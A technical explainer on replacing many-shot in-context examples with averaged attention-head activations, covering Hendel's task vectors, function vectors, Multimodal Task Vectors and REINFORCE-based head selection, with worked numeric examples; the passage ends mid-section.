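# Task vectors for many-shot in-context learning: injecting averaged attention activations in place of long prompts

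## What does it mean to replace a long prompt with activations?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it to the prompt and repeats. Vision-language models do the same with prompts that mix text and images. A user can often get such a model to do a new task by placing worked examples in the prompt before the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the examples take up room in the prompt, and the model has to take account of them again with every question.

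Task vectors may be able to replace the examples in a long prompt. As a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate results, called activations. Researchers can record some of the activations from prompts with examples, average them, and insert the averages into the model when it processes a new question. The prompt then contains only the question. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-documented method of this kind, Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV), which is designed for vision-language models.

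### Examples in the prompt

In in-context learning (ICL), a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", after which a model outputs "Yellow", though nothing in the prompt states the rule. Each example input with its answer is called a shot. A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. The cutoff between few-shot and many-shot varies between papers. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) counts anything under 100 as few, while *AdapShot* (2026) reserves "many-shot" for prompts with hundreds or thousands.

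For some years, models could not accept prompts long enough to test large numbers of examples. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made ICL widely known in 2020, accepted at most 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), and its developers tried 10 to 100 examples. Later models accepted far longer prompts. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed early on that accuracy can rise with hundreds of examples. They tried more than 1,000 on text tasks and found improvements on several of those tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested image tasks with up to almost 2,000 examples and found substantial gains over few-shot prompts in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

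The two models with public weights in the same experiment, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from the examples. This is a problem for anyone without access to a proprietary model's internals, and it is part of why task vectors are interesting. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to a model's internals, so it applies only to open models, for which the evidence that long prompts help was weakest.

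### The room that examples take

A model accepts a limited number of tokens at once, its context length, and images use tokens quickly. Qwen-VL, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a context length of 8,192 tokens by Huang and colleagues' count. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-VL*, describe how it handles a picture. An encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each, and an adapter then compresses the sequence to a fixed 256 vectors, each of which occupies the place of one token. Since 8,192 divided by 256 is 32, thirty-two images fill the context before the user has added a single question or answer. (Qwen-VL also puts a marker token on either side of each image, which brings the figure down to 31.)

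In their main tests of question answering about images, Huang and colleagues averaged activations across 400 examples. At 256 tokens each, the images alone would take 102,400 tokens, 12.5 times what Qwen-VL accepts. Even the figure of 32 images overstates what the model can handle, because Bai and colleagues trained it on mixed text and images in sequences of only 2,048 tokens. That is a quarter of the full context, enough for seven images plus some text.

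Other open models of the period used fewer tokens per image and still fell well short of 400. The first three rows below use token counts from Huang and colleagues. The last two use figures from *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (Alonso and Lapata, 2026) for newer models, each at its most detailed image setting.

| Model | Tokens per image | Context length | Images that fill it | Tokens for 400 images |
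|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 256 | 8,192 | 32 | 102,400 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 144 | 8,192 | 56 | 57,600 |
| Idefics2-8B | 64 | 8,192 | 128 | 25,600 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1,089 | 256,000 | about 235 | 435,600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,120 | 1,000,000 | about 890 | 448,000 |

The newer models in the table change the argument somewhat. At its coarsest setting, Gemma 4 uses 64 tokens per image, so its context window can hold 400 images ten times over. Qwen-VL could not fit 400 images at all, but for many tasks the constraints are now compute and the trade-off between image detail and number of examples. Alonso and Lapata note that long inputs still take a lot of compute to process and that performance degrades as they grow. Text has the same problems. In *AdapShot*'s tests on a text benchmark of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and ran out of memory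 at 1,024.

### What happens inside the model

The activations that could replace the examples depend on how a transformer, the design behind these models, gets from a prompt to its next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA 7B, and each layer adds something to it.

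Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value after a given layer the hidden state at that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it.

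A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, in the usual jargon) transforms the vector at each position separately. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network and $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of the $j$-th attention head.

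The heads in a layer work in parallel. At a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and every token before it, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies each of these tokens' vectors by a learned matrix to get a much shorter vector, then takes the weighted sum of the short vectors. This sum is the attention head activation, the vector that one head outputs at one token. A second learned matrix expands it to full width so the model can add it to the residual stream. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all, and each head's activation has 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries. Huang and colleagues take the activation before the expansion, and Todd and colleagues take it after. This makes no difference to averaging because the expansion is linear, so the average of the expanded vectors equals the expansion of the average.

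The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. It multiplies that state by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Information moves between positions only through the attention heads, so anything the last token's hidden state contains from the examples came through them. The two natural places to write a substitute for the examples are therefore the last token's hidden state and the outputs of the heads that feed it.

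One reason to doubt that activations could replace the examples is that attention lets the last token draw on the examples again at each of the 32 layers, in ways that depend on the question. For instance, a model might find the example most similar to the question and adapt that example's answer. If ICL worked mainly like that, no vector prepared without the question could replace the examples.

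### The experiment of Hendel and colleagues

Hendel and colleagues proposed that ICL has a simpler structure. On their hypothesis the early layers condense the set of examples $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$ that does not depend on the question $x$, and the remaining layers apply the rule encoded in that vector to the question, with no further use of the examples. In symbols,

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta(S))$$

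where $T([S, x])$ is the model's output for the full prompt and $f$ stands for the later layers. They called $\theta$ a task vector.

An ordinary run of the model cannot test this, because the two stages are not isolated from each other. The hidden state that should become $\theta$ is at the final arrow of the prompt, which can attend to the question in the early layers and can still attend to the examples in the later ones. To keep the real question out of $\theta$, Hendel and colleagues ended the example prompt with a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and copied the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. (They also tried blocking attention to the question, which performed poorly.) To keep the later layers from attending to the examples, they started a separate run on a prompt containing only the real question and an arrow, such as "Corn →". When this run reached layer $L$, they replaced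 the arrow's hidden state with the copied one, which is called patching, and let the remaining layers finish. The examples could then affect the answer only through the patched vector.

They tested this on 18 tasks of four types: manipulating letters, translating words, changing grammatical form and recalling facts. A typical letter task was to give the next letter of the alphabet, and a typical factual task was to name a country's capital. Every answer was a single token. The models ranged from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and included three sizes of LLaMA, three sizes of Pythia, and GPT-J 6B. They chose $L$ by measuring accuracy at each candidate layer on separate development data, and all the models did best at a similar intermediate depth.

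Across the models, patching kept around 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with the full set of examples, whereas the models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. For LLaMA 7B, accuracy averaged over the 18 tasks was 13% with the bare question, 76% with the patched vector, and 84% with ordinary ICL.

The averages cover a wide range of results across tasks. In LLaMA 7B, the vector did as well as the examples on country capitals (82% against 80%) and slightly better on the next letter (94% against 88%). But the same model's accuracy on converting a lowercase letter to uppercase fell from 100% with examples to 60% with the vector. In Pythia 2.8B, accuracy on translating English into Spanish fell from 76% to 26%. The compression therefore loses little accuracy on some very simple tasks and a lot on others that look no harder, and nothing in the experiment explains the difference.

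Another test by Hendel and colleagues bears on whether the model normally goes back to the examples. They left the examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another. With examples that called for the past tense of a verb and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two pairs of letter tasks, the model followed the injected task in 77% and 78% of cases. The patched vector thus mostly overrides the examples even though the later layers can still access them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those layers rely on the examples directly. The test is weaker evidence about an unpatched run, where the vector and the examples agree.

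The vectors were also fairly stable. Hendel and colleagues generated 50 for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy questions each time, and vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. This stability makes averaging plausible, because if every new set of examples produced a wholly different vector, the mean of many would be unlikely to encode the task. They also projected a French-to-English vector from LLaMA 13B onto the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt.

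Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and their answers are one token long, and they suggest that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. They also do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that such vectors arise even in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, and that they work in image and multimodal models, but it describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

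At about the same time, Todd and colleagues tested a method closer to the averaging used for many-shot learning. They averaged the last token's hidden state over a set of antonym prompts and added the result at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a single word with no examples. The model then produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to only 9.5%, on questions that GPT-J had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt.

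That is far below what Hendel and colleagues reported, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Todd and colleagues added their vector to the hidden state, while Hendel and colleagues overwrote it. Todd and colleagues also averaged over many prompts instead of using one, and the tasks were different. Averaging is therefore not a safe explanation for the gap, especially since Todd and colleagues got much better results from averages when they summed the mean outputs of a few influential heads into what they call a function vector.

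### Other vectors of the same name or kind

The term "task vector" had an earlier meaning, which remains in use. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task, which means continuing its training on data for that task, and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, before and after fine-tuning, not for an activation. Adding the difference $\tau$ to a model, with some scaling, can improve it at the task, and subtracting $\tau$ can make it worse. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

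Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they borrowed the name, but the two kinds of vector have little else in common. A weight-space task vector for a seven-billion-weight model has seven billion entries, requires training, and alters the model for every input until it is removed. The vector that Hendel and colleagues copied from LLaMA 7B has 4,096 entries, comes from an ordinary run of the model, and affects only the run into which it is patched. From here on, "task vector" means the kind made of activations.

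A closer relative is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour during use by altering its internal activations. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) traces it to Subramani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that adding vectors to hidden states could change the text a model generates, and to Turner and colleagues, who made this a general technique a year later. People have since used it on traits such as honesty, sentiment and the tendency to refuse requests. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), its appeal is that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to apply.

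Injecting a task vector is a case of activation steering, but the usual steering vector has a different origin. It comes from contrasting pairs of texts. In the recipe that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives, each of $N$ prompts has one response that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not. The vector is the mean difference between the activations for the two,

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i^{+} - a_i^{-})$$

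and during use the model's operator adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at a chosen layer, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls contrasting pairs a standard practice in the field, and its own method requires them as well.

A task vector of the kind Hendel and colleagues used involves no subtraction. In a steering vector, subtraction removes whatever the paired texts share and leaves the direction in which they differ. An average over prompts with examples keeps everything those prompts have in common, including the rule, the layout of the prompt and the kind of answer expected. This need not be a defect, because a patched hidden state replaces what was there and has to supply whatever the later layers need. Layout may also be a fair part of what examples contribute. *AutoLexSteer* cites evidence from Tigges and colleagues (2023) that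 ICL often depends more on the format and the set of possible answers than on the correct pairing of inputs with answers. A rise in accuracy after injection is therefore not enough to show that the vector encodes the rule.

### From one prompt to many

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when a model that receives it, with no examples in the prompt, clearly beats its own zero-shot accuracy and comes close to its accuracy with the examples. By this sensible standard, Hendel and colleagues succeeded on many of their tasks. But they made each vector from a single prompt short enough for the model to process whole, and matching the accuracy of a short prompt only saves some computation.

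In the many-shot case, four hundred image examples don't fit in one Qwen-VL prompt, so the model has to process them in small batches, and their activations are combined only by averaging afterwards. Averaging should cancel out the quirks of individual examples and keep what they have in common. But the model can't compare examples in different batches, and the averaged vector is the same for every question, whereas a model with all the examples in its prompt can weight them differently for each question. Can averages over many examples still replace a long prompt despite these limitations?

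## How are the averaged activations computed and injected?

MTV requires a few hundred examples with answers and has two preparation steps. The first computes the average activation of every attention head, and the second chooses which heads will receive their averages. MTV then reuses the same averages for every question in the task.

### Averaging over many short prompts

Huang and colleagues begin by making $T$ prompts. Each contains $N$ examples, drawn at random from the training data, followed by a question without its answer. The model processes each prompt once, and the researchers record the activation of every attention head at the last token. This is the point where the model has to begin its answer. (Their flower-recognition prompts, for instance, end with "Answer:".) They then average each head separately:

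$$\mu_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{\ell j}(I_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the $t$-th prompt, $z_{\ell j}(I_t)$ is the activation of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of that prompt, and $\mu_{\ell j}$ is the mean of that activation over all $T$ prompts. In the main tests on image questions, $N$ was 4 and $T$ was 100, so the means drew on 400 examples with at most four in any prompt.

Averaging activations over 100 prompts of four examples each uses 400 examples, although the model processes only four at a time. Raising the number of prompts, $T$, gives a more precise estimate of the activation that a typical four-example prompt produces, but does not bring the mean closer to what a 400-example prompt would produce. Raising the number of examples per prompt, $N$, would let the model compare more examples with one another, but context length and memory limit $N$. With Qwen-VL, Huang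 and colleagues could fit at most 25 examples on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

In at least one setting, averaging over many prompts improves accuracy only slightly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, introduce SITE, a related method for text that computes its means in the same way. With Llama-3.1-8B, mean accuracy across four sets of text tasks was 57.5% using activations from a single ten-example prompt and 58.5% using activations averaged over 50 such prompts. They attribute the gain to less noise from individual examples. Both versions also used further labelled examples to learn where to inject the activations, so the single-prompt version used more than ten examples in total.

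Todd and colleagues averaged activations only over prompts that the model answered correctly. Huang and colleagues describe no such filter, so their means presumably include activations from four-example prompts that the model answered incorrectly.

### Why the heads are chosen separately

Huang and colleagues choose the heads using a separate set of examples, 100 of them in the tests on image questions. These examples have the exact format of the final task. For instance, if the final prompt will contain only an image and a question, so does each of these prompts, and the known answer serves as the target. The researchers overwrite different sets of heads with their mean activations and use the REINFORCE algorithm to favour the sets that make the right answer more probable.

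They thus choose what to inject separately from where to inject it, because the two kinds of prompt may differ. The averaged activations come from prompts with four examples but are injected into prompts with none, and the heads that matter most in the first kind need not be the ones where injecting a fixed vector helps in the second. In the flower task, however, each test question comes with two labelled photographs, one of each candidate species, and the model has to decide which species a third photograph shows. The labelled photographs stay in the prompt when the model is in use, so the prompts for choosing heads include them too.

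Separating the choice of heads from the computation of means also lets a user keep the heads chosen for one task and compute new means for a similar one, as Huang and colleagues did with two sets of image questions. Their evidence that separation improves accuracy is less convincing. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, MTV scored 8.6 percentage points higher than an older method that finds the values and the heads together. But the older method used only ten prompts with one example each, so the gap could have other causes.

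To answer a new question, the model processes a prompt without the 400 examples, and the software replaces the activation at each chosen head with the mean. Along with the question, the VizWiz prompt includes instructions to study "the given examples", although it contains no examples, and to respond "unanswerable" if the question can't be answered.

### A small example

Suppose that a layer has two heads, A and B, whose activations have two entries each, and that $T$ is 3.

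| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Prompt 2 | (1, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| Prompt 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Mean | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose also that only head A is chosen. The model receives a new question with no examples, and heads A and B compute (0, −1) and (1, 2). The software replaces A's activation with (2, 1) and keeps B's. The layer joins the two into (2, 1, 1, 2) instead of (0, −1, 1, 2), multiplies this by its output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The model then continues as usual.

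Overwriting one attention head's activation does not affect the other heads in the same layer, because they run in parallel. It can affect every head in later layers, because they take the changed residual stream as input.

### Replacement, mixing and addition

MTV replaces the original activation $z$ with the mean $\mu$. Park and colleagues mix the two:

$$z' = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\,\mu$$

Each head has its own weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, learned from labelled examples. A weight of 1 fully replaces the head's activation and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged, so MTV amounts to the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

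Todd and colleagues use addition. They take the mean outputs $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ of a small set $\mathcal{A}$ of influential heads (ten in GPT-J), after expansion to full width, sum them into a function vector $v$, and add it to the hidden state at one layer $k$:

$$v = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_k = h_k + v$$

The heads can come from several layers, but the vector enters at a single layer, about a third of the way through the model. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that all layers add to the same residual stream, and they cite earlier evidence that swapping neighbouring layers has little effect on a transformer's behaviour. With this vector, GPT-J reached 57.5% on the six tasks where adding an averaged hidden state had given 9.5%.

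The three forms differ in how much of the question they preserve. Suppose a second question makes head A compute (5, 3), where the first gave (0, −1). The table shows the result of each form with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. In the addition example, the function vector is made from head A alone and added at A's own layer.

| Form | Result | First question | Second question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
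| No injection | $z$ | (0, −1) | (5, 3) | (5, 4) |
| Replacement | $\mu$ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Mixing | $(1-\alpha)z + \alpha\mu$ | (1, 0) | (3.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Addition | $z + \mu$ | (2, 0) | (7, 4) | (5, 4) |

Replacement removes the difference between the questions, mixing multiplies it by $1-\alpha$, and addition keeps all of it. The risk with addition is that the sum can be larger than anything the later layers normally receive. Here the sum, (7, 4), is about twice as long as the longest activation head A produced in the three prompts.

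Replacement and mixing may differ less in practice than their formulas suggest. Most of the weights that Park and colleagues learned were near 0 or 1. When they rounded the weights, which meant fully replacing about half of the model's heads at the last token, average accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 58.5% with mixing. So mixing may help mainly by making the choice of heads easier to learn, since gradient descent can adjust continuous weights.

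Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, combine mixing with addition and do without individual heads. They work with the whole output of each layer's attention, $a_\ell$, and of its feed-forward network, $m_\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar{a}_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\,a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar{m}_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\,m_\ell)$$

The bars mark means over the examples. Each layer has four learned numbers. Setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 gives the unmodified model, and training starts close to that, with $\lambda$ at 0.1. Because the model processes each example alone, the order of the examples has no effect, but the model also can't use one example to interpret another.

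### Which tokens receive the injection

Park and colleagues inject the averaged activations only once, at the last token of the prompt, even when the answer has several tokens and the model must run once for each. They rely on the key-value cache to carry the effect forward. This cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens.

For every token, each head computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and a value, which is the vector they receive from it. The model computes both from the token's hidden state and stores them. An injection changes the hidden state at the last prompt token, so the higher layers store different keys and values for it. Later tokens in the answer then attend to these altered entries. Park and colleagues chose a single injection partly to avoid steering the text too strongly as it grows.

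Injecting at the last token also leaves the model's processing of the image and the rest of the question unchanged, because earlier tokens can't attend to a later one. Li and colleagues recorded their means only at the last token of each example, but they inject them at every token of the question, which changes how the model represents the question.

It is less clear whether MTV overwrites the heads again for each token of the answer. Huang and colleagues define the means at the last token but don't specify whether the overwriting repeats. Park and colleagues list MTV among the methods that inject at multiple positions. Repeating the injection would make no difference when the answer is a single letter, as in the flower task, but answers to the image questions could be ten tokens long. The means come from the position just before an answer begins, and Huang and colleagues chose the heads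 by their effect on the first answer token alone. If MTV does repeat the overwriting, it also injects means suited to starting an answer into the middle of one, and the preparation doesn't test whether they work there.

Todd and colleagues tested repeated injection on ordinary sentences by adding the function vector at the last prompt token and at every token that GPT-J generated. The vector for translating single English words into French sometimes led the model to translate the whole sentence. Asked to complete a sentence about a synonym for "link", it gave the French word and then continued in French. The vector for capital cities had a more limited effect. The model completed a sentence about the Netherlands with "Amsterdam" and went on in normal English about other Dutch cities. Repeated injection may not explain the French continuation, because a model that has just written a French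 word may continue in French without further steering.

### What replacement and averaging remove

When a mean replaces a head's activation, the head's output no longer depends on the question. If every head in every layer were overwritten at the last token, no information from the rest of the prompt would reach that token, and the model would begin its answer the same way whatever the question. MTV can therefore work only if the heads it doesn't overwrite carry enough information about the question to the last token.

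Hendel and colleagues' patch instead discards all the information accumulated at the last token up to the patched layer, but all the heads in later layers can still attend to the question.

Park and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong heads by overwriting the half with low learned weights, using means from the same prompts. On 57 text tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, accuracy fell from 9.9% without injection to 3.7%, whereas overwriting the high-weight heads raised it to 88.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many academic subjects, overwriting the low-weight heads lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 7.5%. The model may have needed those heads to process the question, or the means may have misdirected the later layers because they were placed in unsuitable heads, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

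Averaging is meant to cancel out the details of individual examples, but it also cancels variation that the task may need. In the small example, the first two prompts gave head B opposite activations, so the mean of its three activations is only a third as long as each of them. Something similar could happen on VizWiz, where some photographs are too poor to answer the question from. If a head had the activation (3, 0) for usable photographs and (−3, 0) for useless ones, and the two were equally common, its mean would be (0, 0), and averaging over more examples would not help. The selection step could leave this head unchanged, but then the head would convey nothing from the examples.

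*Where and What Matters* (Ma, Gou et al., 2025) criticises MTV for averaging many examples into one fixed vector, which it argues loses task-specific detail. Its method, STV, sorts the recorded activations of each chosen head into 16 clusters and injects the centre of one cluster. For the head in the VizWiz illustration, that centre would be close to (3, 0) or (−3, 0), both of which the head produces, unlike the average, (0, 0). With Qwen-VL, STV reached 58.3% on VizWiz, against 45.6% for MTV. STV also chooses heads differently, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from avoiding the average. It still injects the same centre for every question, so a head that receives it can't distinguish a usable photograph from a useless one.

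## How is it decided which attention heads to overwrite?

A model with 1,024 attention heads, such as LLaMA 7B, has 2^1,024 possible sets of heads to overwrite, which is too many to test. Picking heads at random is unreliable. When Park and colleagues copied the activations of random heads from ten-example prompts into runs without examples, accuracy depended heavily on which heads they picked.

A head is a good one to overwrite if its mean activation gives later layers useful information about the task and the model can do the task without what the head would have computed from the question. Researchers have chosen heads mainly by testing them one at a time, searching over combinations, ranking them by how much examples change their activations, or learning a weight for each.

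### Testing one head at a time

Todd and colleagues use causal mediation analysis, which changes one part of a system and measures the effect on the outcome. They begin with prompts whose examples have scrambled answers, so that "hot" might appear with the opposite of "tall". Such a prompt keeps its layout and its stock of answers but no longer shows the rule. They then overwrite one head at the last token with its mean from intact prompts and measure the rise in the probability of the right answer:

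$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the scrambled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many prompts and all their tasks, then kept the heads with the highest averages. They kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, which is about 2% of the heads in each model.

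The ten heads in GPT-J are mostly in its early-middle layers. From the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as expected if they carry information about the task to the position where the model responds. Adding the sum of their mean activations when the model was given scrambled prompts raised accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8%.

The same vectors reached only 57.5% on bare questions. One possible reason is that a scrambled prompt already shows the layout and the kind of answer expected, which is presumably why GPT-J scored 39.1% on scrambled prompts and 5.5% on bare questions. A head that conveys only layout adds little to a scrambled prompt, so it ranks low, even though it might help on a bare question.

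Because Todd and colleagues average over tasks, they use the same ten heads for antonyms, capital cities and French translation, and only the mean head outputs differ. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that this gives every selected head equal weight and ignores all the others. For their "learnable task vector", they learn a separate weight for each head by gradient descent on scrambled prompts. At each layer they add the weighted sum of that layer's mean head outputs to the hidden state. For GPT-J this means learning 448 weights instead of choosing ten heads.

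Testing heads one at a time can also miss useful combinations. If two heads help only when both are overwritten with their mean activations, neither shows an effect alone, so both rank too low to be selected.

### Searching over combinations

*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) searched for whole sets of places to overwrite in MAE-VQGAN, a model that completes pictures. Given a grid with an example input, its output, a new input and an empty quarter, the model fills in the empty quarter. The tasks were to separate an object from its background, brighten a dark picture, colour a grey one and fill in a missing square. Hojel and colleagues averaged activations from grids with an example, then looked for places where inserting those averages would let the model do the task in grids without one.

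Their search makes the choice of places random and gradually improves the odds. For each head $i$ it stores a number $\theta_i$ and converts it into a probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. It then draws a 1 with that probability, which means "overwrite", or a 0, which means "leave alone". One draw for every head makes a mask $m$. (Hojel and colleagues drew separately for different regions of the picture within each head, which made the search larger but did not change its logic.)

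To improve the probabilities they used REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It tries random choices and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Let $R(m)$ be the reward for mask $m$, a score that is higher when the model does better with that mask. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_m P(m)\,R(m), \qquad P(m) = \prod_i p_i^{m_i}(1-p_i)^{1-m_i}$$

The search needs the slope of $J$ with respect to each $\theta_i$. The reward for a given mask does not depend on $\theta$, so only $P(m)$ changes. The derivative of $P$ equals $P$ times the derivative of $\log P$, and for this formula the derivative of $\log P$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is simply $m_i - p_i$. Therefore

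$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_m P(m)\,R(m)\,\frac{\partial \log P(m)}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(m)\,(m_i - p_i)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over random masks, so we can estimate it by running the model on a sample of masks, without differentiating the model. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves this expectation unchanged, because $m_i - p_i$ has mean zero, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. The constant is often the mean reward of the sample.

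For a language model, the reward can be the log probability of the right answer. Suppose there are two heads, A and B, each with $p_i = 0.5$, and the search tries each of the four possible masks once. The last two columns show the reward minus its mean (−0.9), multiplied by $m_i - p_i$ for each head.

| Mask (A, B) | Probability of right answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Term for A | Term for B |
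|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 67% | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 55% | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| (0, 1) | 25% | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 30% | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Average | | −0.9 | 0 | **+0.20** | **−0.05** |

The gradients are +0.20 for A and −0.05 for B. A plain step of size 1 moves $\theta_A$ from 0 to 0.20 and $\theta_B$ from 0 to −0.05, so the probability of overwriting A rises to 0.55 and the probability of overwriting B falls to 0.49.

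Subtracting the mean made no difference here because every mask appeared exactly once, but it does matter when the sample is uneven. If the search draws only (1, 0) and (1, 1), the raw rewards give A a gradient of −0.25, which makes the search less likely to overwrite A, even though overwriting it helps. Subtracting the mean makes A's gradient 0, which is sensible because the sample has no mask without A to compare against.

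The search can also find heads that help only together. If the mask (1, 1) has a reward of −0.4 and the other three masks have a reward of −1.2, both heads get a gradient of +0.10, although testing either head alone would show no benefit.

Hojel and colleagues started every probability at about 0.27. At each of 600 steps, they tried 32 masks on each of ten images, for a total of 192,000 runs of the model. On separating objects from backgrounds, the resulting masks scored 0.353 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.230 for causal mediation and 0.338 for the original model with an example in the grid. On colouring, the error was 0.453 with REINFORCE, 0.895 with causal mediation and 0.618 for the original model with an example.

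This comparison is somewhat unfair to causal mediation, because Hojel and colleagues always overwrote the top quarter of the places it ranked, while REINFORCE could select any number. But they also tried a simpler random search over combinations, and it too beat causal mediation on all four tasks. The advantage seems to come from testing places together, not only from REINFORCE.

### The search in MTV

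Huang and colleagues adapted this search to vision-language models, using much less computation. They reserve 100 labelled examples for choosing heads and process them one at a time. For each example, they draw 32 masks, run the model with each mask, and update the sampling probabilities using the log-probability of the first answer token as the reward. The whole search takes 3,200 runs and 100 updates. At the end, they draw one mask at random from the learned probabilities and use it for every question.

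Their printed pseudocode takes the gradient of the average reward directly and leaves out the log-probability factor that produces $m_i - p_i$ in the derivation above. Read literally, this could not work. Once the search has drawn its zeros and ones, the rewards no longer contain $\theta$, so the gradient is zero. The pseudocode is probably an abbreviation, since Huang and colleagues name REINFORCE as its basis. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026), which presents a privacy-protecting version of MTV, also describes the search as using policy gradients, the family of methods that includes the formula above.

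The pseudocode doesn't subtract a mean reward either. That omission would not stop the search from working, but it would make each update noisier.

### Ranking heads by how much examples change them

Ma and colleagues do not search for places at all. In STV, they run the model on each of $T$ questions twice, once with examples in the prompt and once without, and measure how far each head's activation moves:

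$$\bar\Delta_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert A_{\ell j}(c_t) - A_{\ell j}(q_t)\big\rVert_2$$

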